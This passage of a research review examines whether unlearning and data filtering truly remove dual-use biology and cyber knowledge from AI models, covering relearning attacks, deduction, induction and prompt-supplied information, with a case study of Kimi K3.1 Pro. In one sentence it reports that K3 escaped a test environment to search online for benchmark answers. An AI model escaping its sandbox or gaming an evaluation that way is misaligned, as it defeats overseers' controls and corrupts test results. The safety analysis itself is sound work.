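The most serious problem is that a developer can aim for slow relearning directly. Deeb and Roger warned that relearning time is unreliable for methods designed to make further training difficult. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, have since proposed a measure of slowness together with an unlearning method that tries to maximise it. The measure adds up a model's remaining error on the forget set over the whole course of relearning:

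delay = ∫ (error at time t − error when fully relearned) dt

For ordinary gradient descent, and under simplifying assumptions, they show that the delay is at most the product of two numbers. The first is how far the model's loss on the forget set is above its fully relearned level. The second, the condition number, measures how unevenly the loss curves in different directions around the model's current weights, which affects how fast training can reduce it. Their method raises the first with gradient ascent and the second by mixing random noise into the weights. The noise may destroy knowledge, as in Lee and colleagues' work, but a high condition number would slow relearning even if the knowledge were still there.

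Tran and Woo's results depend heavily on the form of the attack. On image classifiers, the method combined a long delay with accuracy close to that of retrained models. On image generators, adding gradient ascent and noise to an existing unlearning method shortened the delay, from 538 to 517 in one case and from 530 to 507 in another. They attribute this reversal to the different training algorithm they used for relearning on the generators.

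Testers can reduce this problem by trying several forms of further training and reporting the one that restores the knowledge fastest, as Lee and colleagues did. They also compared short and long attacks. RepNoise and another method designed to resist relearning did significantly worse as the attacks grew stronger, so a short test alone would have overstated their resistance.

### Other reasons for fast relearning

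A model may relearn quickly because it is a capable learner, rather than because it retained the knowledge. In the medical experiment, larger models needed less further training in proportion to their pretraining, whether they were filtered or unlearned. Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite trend in protein models, so there is no general rule for converting relearning times between model sizes. As with test scores, the comparison model has to match the unlearned model in size and training.

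The choice of measure can also make relearning look fast. *Beyond Data Filtering*, the medical experiment, and Roland and colleagues all measured how well a model predicts text on the subject, which depends on style and vocabulary as well as facts. A model trained on medical papers may quickly pick up how such papers are written. Roland and colleagues guarded against this by including general scientific papers, prepared in the same way, in every model's training data. O'Brien and colleagues instead tested their models on WMDP questions, which comes closer to measuring factual knowledge, but clues in the answer options can again help a model guess.

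## Dual-use knowledge reconstructed from general principles

If an unlearned model does well on every test described so far, its weights probably no longer contain the removed facts. It may still be able to give the right answers, because it retains ordinary scientific knowledge and some ability to reason, and because users can add information.

A model could deduce a missing fact from facts it kept, infer it from hints scattered through its training data, or find it in the prompt. To prevent all three, a developer would have to remove the supporting facts as well, find the hints, and control what users send to the model.

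### Deduction from retained facts

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, use an invented family as their example. A developer makes a model forget that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. The model still knows that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier. The example assumes that a husband's children are also his wife's, so anyone who gets these two facts from the model can work out the forgotten one.

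They call a fact deeply unlearned only if nobody could deduce it from what the model still knows. In symbols, K is everything the model knew before, U is the set of facts that unlearning removed, and R is a set of logical rules. The deductive closure, Ω, contains the remaining facts and everything that follows from them under the rules. The fact k is deeply unlearned if

k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

where K \ U means the facts in K that are not in U. In the example, the developer has to remove the target fact and one of the two supporting facts, and either will do. There are therefore two minimal sets of facts whose removal is enough. Wu and colleagues' main measure, recall, is the share of a minimal set that the method removed, using whichever set it came closest to completing. A method that removed only the target fact would have a recall of 1/2. Any recall below 1 means that somebody could still deduce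 the target.

To test existing methods, they invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, and wrote 48 rules about how family relationships imply one another. They fine-tuned four models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on these facts, then tried to remove each of 55 relationships separately. Gradient ascent could remove only the target fact with little other damage, but removing the supporting facts too was much more destructive. Among attempts with a recall of at least 0.8, gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B had the best average result, keeping 77% of the other facts, though a recall of 0.8 isn't enough to block the deduction.

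One reason is that blocking every route to a single fact can require removing more than ten others. The damage also fell mainly on closely related knowledge. With gradient ascent, the two Llama models kept more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family relationships. If the same is true of hazardous biology, blocking deductions would mostly damage knowledge of ordinary biology.

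The experiment has two limits. The models learned the facts about the invented family through fine-tuning, and facts learned that way may be easier to remove than facts learned in pretraining. Wu and colleagues also asked about each fact separately and did the deductions themselves, so the results show that the premises survived, but not that the models could combine them. This second limit matters mainly when the user lacks the expertise to do the reasoning and relies on the model for it.

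Later work has extended the idea. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) describes the task as tracing a fact back to its premises and choosing which of them to remove. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) builds a benchmark from six simple forms of inference, including substituting one name for another. For instance, a model that has lost a fact about Mark Twain may still have it under his real name, Samuel Clemens. All of these approaches require someone to write down the rules that connect the facts. That is possible for a family tree, but nobody has a complete list of the ways one biological fact can imply another.

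### Induction from scattered hints

A model can sometimes infer a fact from many texts even though none of them states it. Suppose a developer removes every chess manual that recommends a reply to the Sicilian Defence but keeps a large collection of recorded games. None of the games contains the recommendation, but strong players choose the same few replies again and again, so a model trained on the games could learn which replies they prefer.

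*Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether language models can make this kind of inference. Researchers fine-tuned models on data that only implied a piece of information, then asked for it directly. In experiments covering five tasks from different fields, the models could state the implied information and use it in new tasks without first writing out any reasoning. GPT-4 did better than the older GPT-3.5, which suggests that stronger models are better at this. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reviews a related result in which models trained on examples of a behaviour could describe that behaviour when asked.

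Fine-tuning a model on examples sometimes worked where showing it the same kind of examples in a prompt had failed. So even if a tester puts the hints in a prompt and gets no answer, they may still be unsafe to leave in the training data.

Filters that judge one document at a time are badly suited to this problem. O'Brien and colleagues' list of terms, for example, could not catch documents that reveal a fact only in combination. How often this happens in practice is unknown. In the experiments, researchers built the data to contain the hints, whereas in pretraining the hints would be mixed with vast amounts of unrelated text. *Connecting the Dots* calls for more realistic tasks.

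Through induction, a model may also infer a fact during training and store it in its weights, where it could be hard to distinguish from a fact the model had read. Researchers don't yet know how models represent inferred information. If models do store it, a developer could filter out every text that contains a fact and still end up with a model that retains it. A baseline model never trained on those texts would retain the fact too if its training data included the same hints, so comparing the two models' scores would not reveal the problem.

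### Information supplied in the prompt

As Bogen and colleagues noted, a user can supply the missing information in the prompt. In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue that this would defeat even exact unlearning, which controls only what a model has learned in training. They conclude that developers will need to filter content for forbidden knowledge as well.

The open-book test in *Deep Ignorance* supports this argument, since the filtered models did well once they could read a text containing the answer. O'Brien and colleagues required each of its 1,000 multiple-choice questions to have one correct answer that an expert would know anyway, to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract of the relevant paper, and to be trivial for a non-expert with it. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the abstracts, but no combination of defences held when the researchers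 both trained the model further on the subject and gave it the abstract.

The result shows that filtered models can read about the forbidden subject, but it is much weaker evidence that they can reason about it. The questions were meant to be trivial for anyone with the abstract, so a model could answer by finding the right phrase in it. Combining several papers to solve a new problem is much harder, and the test doesn't measure how well a model with 6.9 billion parameters, or a far stronger one, could do that without having studied the subject.

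O'Brien and colleagues also doubt that this weakness always adds much danger. If a model needs a search tool to find the information, a person could use the same tool to find and read it without the model. They suggest that a company that keeps its weights private could even make use of the weakness by connecting the filtered model to a database of dual-use knowledge for trusted users only.

### Predicting viral proteins from other proteins

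Measuring how much a model can work out from permitted data is easier for a skill than for a list of facts. Maiwald and colleagues measured this for a skill in October 2026 using protein language models, which learn from the sequences of amino acids that make up proteins rather than from text. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some on a full set of proteins and some on a set without viral proteins.

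One of their tests measures how well a model predicts the effects of mutations. The model ranks a protein's mutations, and the researchers compare its ranking with laboratory measurements. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The table shows how much the average correlation rose from the smallest model to the largest.

| Proteins tested | Gain, trained on all proteins | Gain, trained without viral proteins | Share of the gain kept (95% interval) |
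|---|---|---|---|
| Viral | 0.196 | 0.071 | 36% (13–60%) |
| Non-viral | 0.232 | 0.231 | 99% (96–103%) |

The 36% is a share of the improvement that came with model size, not of the models' total ability. Since the filtered models had no viral proteins to learn from, their improvement on viral proteins must have come from what they learned about other proteins. Some of what they learned is probably general knowledge of how proteins behave. Filtering harmed predictions of a viral protein's stability less than predictions of its biological fitness, as one would expect if stability depends more on principles that all proteins share. But the filter left in non-viral proteins that closely resemble viral ones, so part of the improvement may come from those.

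The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size. On mutation prediction it was not statistically significant in the smaller models, but it reached 0.068 at 650 million parameters and 0.124 at 3 billion. Larger models learned more from the permitted proteins, but they gained even more from viral proteins when those were included. This is evidence against the idea that a big enough model can derive a missing subject from general principles, at least at these sizes. When the researchers removed only some families of viruses, performance fell mainly on those families, so the models seem to have needed data on each family to predict its proteins well.

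Training on permitted data can still recover much of the performance lost to filtering. In a further experiment, the researchers trained the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins only. Its correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model. After the same training, the unfiltered model was still 0.091 ahead.

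The 36% figure is very uncertain, as its interval shows. It rests on one training run per model and 31 sets of measurements on viral proteins. Most of the average loss came from a single family of viruses, which the unfiltered model predicted best, while two other families showed almost no loss. A small loss could mean that knowledge of other proteins was a good substitute, or that the unfiltered model had learned little about those viruses.

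Filtering became more effective as the models grew, when measured against an unfiltered model of the same size, but the larger filtered models were still better at predicting viral proteins than the smaller ones. Roland and colleagues saw the same pattern in language models with virology removed. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models is useful for judging whether the filter worked, but what the filtered model can do matters more for assessing danger. Maiwald and colleagues measured only ability on viral proteins and did not try to convert it into a risk of harm.

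### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the hacking test

The most prominent recent case is Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, a much larger model tested on a different skill. After the cuts to its training data, it still scored 81% on the company's hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a version without the cuts and 33.3% for K3. Calculated the same way as the protein results, the released version kept 83% of the gain over K3 (47.7 of 57.2 points).

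This result doesn't show 83% transfer from permitted data. The filtered protein models were trained without any viral proteins, but K3's training did not exclude software flaws in the same way. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more training across hundreds of kinds of task. K3 may already have contained a lot of knowledge about software flaws that it couldn't yet use, and better general skills may have made that knowledge usable.

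K3 already had some ability of this kind. When UK and US government evaluators had it attack a simulated company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, according to NIST, the US standards institute. The most capable US models reached step 28.5.

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyber-related data from both the training text and the tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, but kept general coding. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot said that the hacking ability rose steadily as training continued, and traced it to security content in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning.

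These accounts leave at least four explanations for the remaining 81%, and several of them could be true at once.

| Possible source of the ability | Why it is plausible | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack material that the cuts missed | Security content was mixed into general training data | How much of it was left |
| Knowledge from K3 | The new model started from K3's weights | How much K3 knew but couldn't use |
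| General programming skill | Finding a flaw requires reading and testing code, which Moonshot kept training | What a skilled programming model with no security training would score |
| Information in the test | The model received each program's source code and a short hint | What it would score without them |

Only general programming skill counts as reconstruction in the strict sense. The hint makes the test partly open-book, which favours a model that has good general skills but lacks specialist knowledge. A model may also find answers during a test. Constantin reports that K3 escaped a test environment in August 2026 to look for a benchmark's answers online, though neither news report describes K3.1 Pro doing so.

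The 9.5-point gap may also understate the effect of the cuts. The share of tasks the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. Maier adds that a task counted as solved if the model managed it within three attempts, which can hide a difference between two strong models. If every task were equally hard and each attempt independent, the scores would correspond to single-attempt success rates of about 54% and 43%. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so this is only a rough estimate, but it shows how much the scoring rule can shrink a gap.

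### Why skills resist tests based on separate facts

Deeb and Roger's test, which trains a model on some removed facts and tests it on others, can't settle a case like this. The test requires facts that can't be inferred from one another, but a skill is useful because it carries over between problems.

Suppose, for example, that a developer tries to remove multiplication from a model, and a tester then trains the model on half of a large set of multiplication problems. If the model solves the other half, it may have recovered the old skill or learned to multiply from the tester's training. A model that had never learned multiplication might well improve too, so success on the second half would not be evidence of retention. Software flaws are less uniform than multiplication problems, but many share a cause or a method of attack, so the same objection applies to tests for knowledge of them.

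Deeb and Roger's definition of removal also breaks down, because it relies on imaginary worlds in which the answer to a question differs, and 7 × 8 is 56 in every possible world. The entropy of the answer is zero, so the mutual information between the answer and the weights must be zero as well:

I(U(θ); Y) ≤ H(Y) = 0

By this definition, a model that multiplies perfectly contains no information about multiplication.

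Facts that follow from other facts have the opposite problem. A model that still knows the date of the WHO's 75th anniversary always has information about the founding year, so unlearning can never bring the measure to zero. Restricting the definition to facts that nobody could guess avoids both problems but excludes skills and much of science.

### Successful removal and remaining danger

Removal may have succeeded even if the model can reconstruct the fact, because a model never trained on the fact might work out the same answer without any specific trace of it in its weights. Counting such an answer as a failure would push the developer to remove the supporting knowledge too. Wu and colleagues' experiment shows how much knowledge can be lost this way, even when the target is a single invented relationship.

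A malicious user can use an answer equally well whether the model remembered it or derived it. A developer who reports only that the knowledge is gone could mislead the public about what the model can do. From a safety standpoint, the safeguard has failed if the model can reconstruct the knowledge, even if the unlearning worked perfectly.

The two verdicts are compatible because they concern different questions. The disagreement is over how often a reconstructed answer is as useful as a stored one. A model can recall a stored fact in one step, but a derivation can go wrong at any step. If a derivation takes five steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will reach the right answer only 59% of the time. At 99% per step, the figure is 95%. Removing facts may therefore hinder a weak model much more than a strong one, so results from models with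 a few billion parameters may be a poor guide to the leading models.

Reasoning alone can't produce a stranger's birthday, and many scientific results likewise had to be found by experiment. Removal should protect best against the use of facts like these, as long as the user can't look them up. It should protect least against the misuse of skills such as programming, where permitted and forbidden uses require mostly the same abilities.

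Whether a model is judged safe also depends on what other models are available. AsiaOne reports that Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". K3.1 Pro may well meet that standard, since Moonshot reports that a rival open model, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7% on the same test. Someone defending a computer system might care more that anyone can download a model that solves four out of five of these tasks.
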